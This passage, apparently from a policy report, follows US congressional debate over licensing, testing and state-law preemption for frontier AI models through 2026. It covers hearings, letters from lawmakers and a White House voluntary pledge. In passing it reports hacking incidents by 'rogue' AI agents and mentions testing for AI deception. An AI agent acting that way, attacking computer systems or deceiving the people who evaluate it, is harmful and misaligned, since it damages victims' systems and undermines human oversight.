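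Thune and Cruz had both changed their positions considerably. In 2023 Thune had proposed self-certification as the alternative to licensing, and his bill with Klobuchar expressly barred the Secretary of Commerce from prohibiting a release on the basis of a company's risk assessment. Cruz blocked Hawley's bill on AI lawsuits in December 2023. At the May 2025 hearing he warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and Cantwell suggested that Cruz's unwillingness to negotiate had helped kill seven bills the committee had approved the year before. None of the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024 had the support of a majority leader or the chairman of the committee that would receive the bill.

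The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The same question had stopped the licensing debate in 2023, when Kennedy asked Altman for a list of tests. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, but later said the committee might hold one in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week.

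### September 2026

That month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. More hacking incidents involving AI agents had come to light. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to the country's computer systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

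Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, sent a similar letter to House leaders the next day. Ten members signed it, including the Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. They described the recent incidents as "warning shots" and wrote that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills that the House could take up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) notes that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

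House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." President Trump wrote on his social network that AI "taking over the World" was a "HOAX" and that China would not hold back its own AI. Three months earlier, his administration had cut off access to two models over a security risk, so he evidently objected more to regulation by Congress than to government control.

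On September 29 Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives. The executives signed a White House document that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and described "layers of controls and audits" that the companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding." Blumenthal had dismissed the voluntary promises that Biden obtained in 2023 as unenforceable, and the same objection applies to this document.

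Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the following day. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party. He announced a bill to make companies liable for designing AI recklessly and users liable for deploying it recklessly, close to what he had asked for in May 2023. He said Altman had declined an invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties.

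Two of the witnesses wanted the law to act at different stages. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, recommended requiring evaluations while companies are developing their models and using them internally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing consumer protection law and state injury law could already hold developers accountable, though he also wanted Congress to make them strictly liable. Prosecutors would have more trouble, he said, because hacking laws often require proof of intent. Ohm's approach suits the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim, but lawsuits are slow, as Marcus pointed out to Hawley in 2023.

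Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the hearing. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, which the licensing plans of 2023 had hardly mentioned, became the main obstacle to agreement. By then, states had passed their own frontier AI laws. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 share common requirements, and OpenAI treated them as the basis for a federal law. It called this approach "reverse federalism," in which states develop the rules, Congress adopts them nationally, and federal law then displaces state laws on the same risks.

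Congress had already tried to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so companies that wanted a single national standard still needed Congress to pass one.

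The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while still letting states regulate how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum for state rules into a maximum, and his group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts. The FRONTIER Act also sought uniform national standards.

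The companies disagreed with each other on this as well. Anthropic argued that Congress should preempt state laws only if it enacted a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then only state rules on the same specific functions. Obeying federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Khan warned that Congress can cancel a state law on the day it passes a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop working tests. If preemption came first, companies would be free of S.B. 53, which is already in force, before federal rules could replace it.

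Supporters of preemption point to cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute review of a frontier AI framework that Cantwell proposed that autumn, argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state rules. The institute called a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." That argument is strong when state laws conflict but weaker for frontier safety, where three large states have passed similar laws that apply to only a few rich companies.

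Congress could make preemption conditional, so that state frontier laws end only when a federal agency certifies that its tests are ready. Companies would then have a reason to help CAISI succeed quickly. But the decision to certify would attract lobbying, and a future administration could certify the tests too early.

### December 2026

By early December, Congress had passed no law that licensed frontier models or required the government to test them. The bills before it ranged from audits in the FRONTIER Act, through compulsory tests and emergency shutdowns, to a true license in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Schiff's bill brought back a requirement very similar to the one Altman had described in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025.

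All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats are due to take control of the next one. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, would be the natural choice to replace Cruz as chair. The new leaders will be more open to regulation than Johnson was, but a contested bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Any law on frontier AI before 2029 will therefore probably need substantial Republican support, and many Republicans want preemption in return.

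Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. Lieu had privately asked the party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House, and the idea is now in dispute. Such a committee could bring together work now split among many House committees. It would also take attention, and perhaps bills, away from the chairs of Energy and Commerce, Science and other standing committees, who have waited years for those posts. House select committees usually hold hearings and write reports but cannot send legislation to the floor. The House can make exceptions, as it did in 2002 for the select committee that handled the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security.
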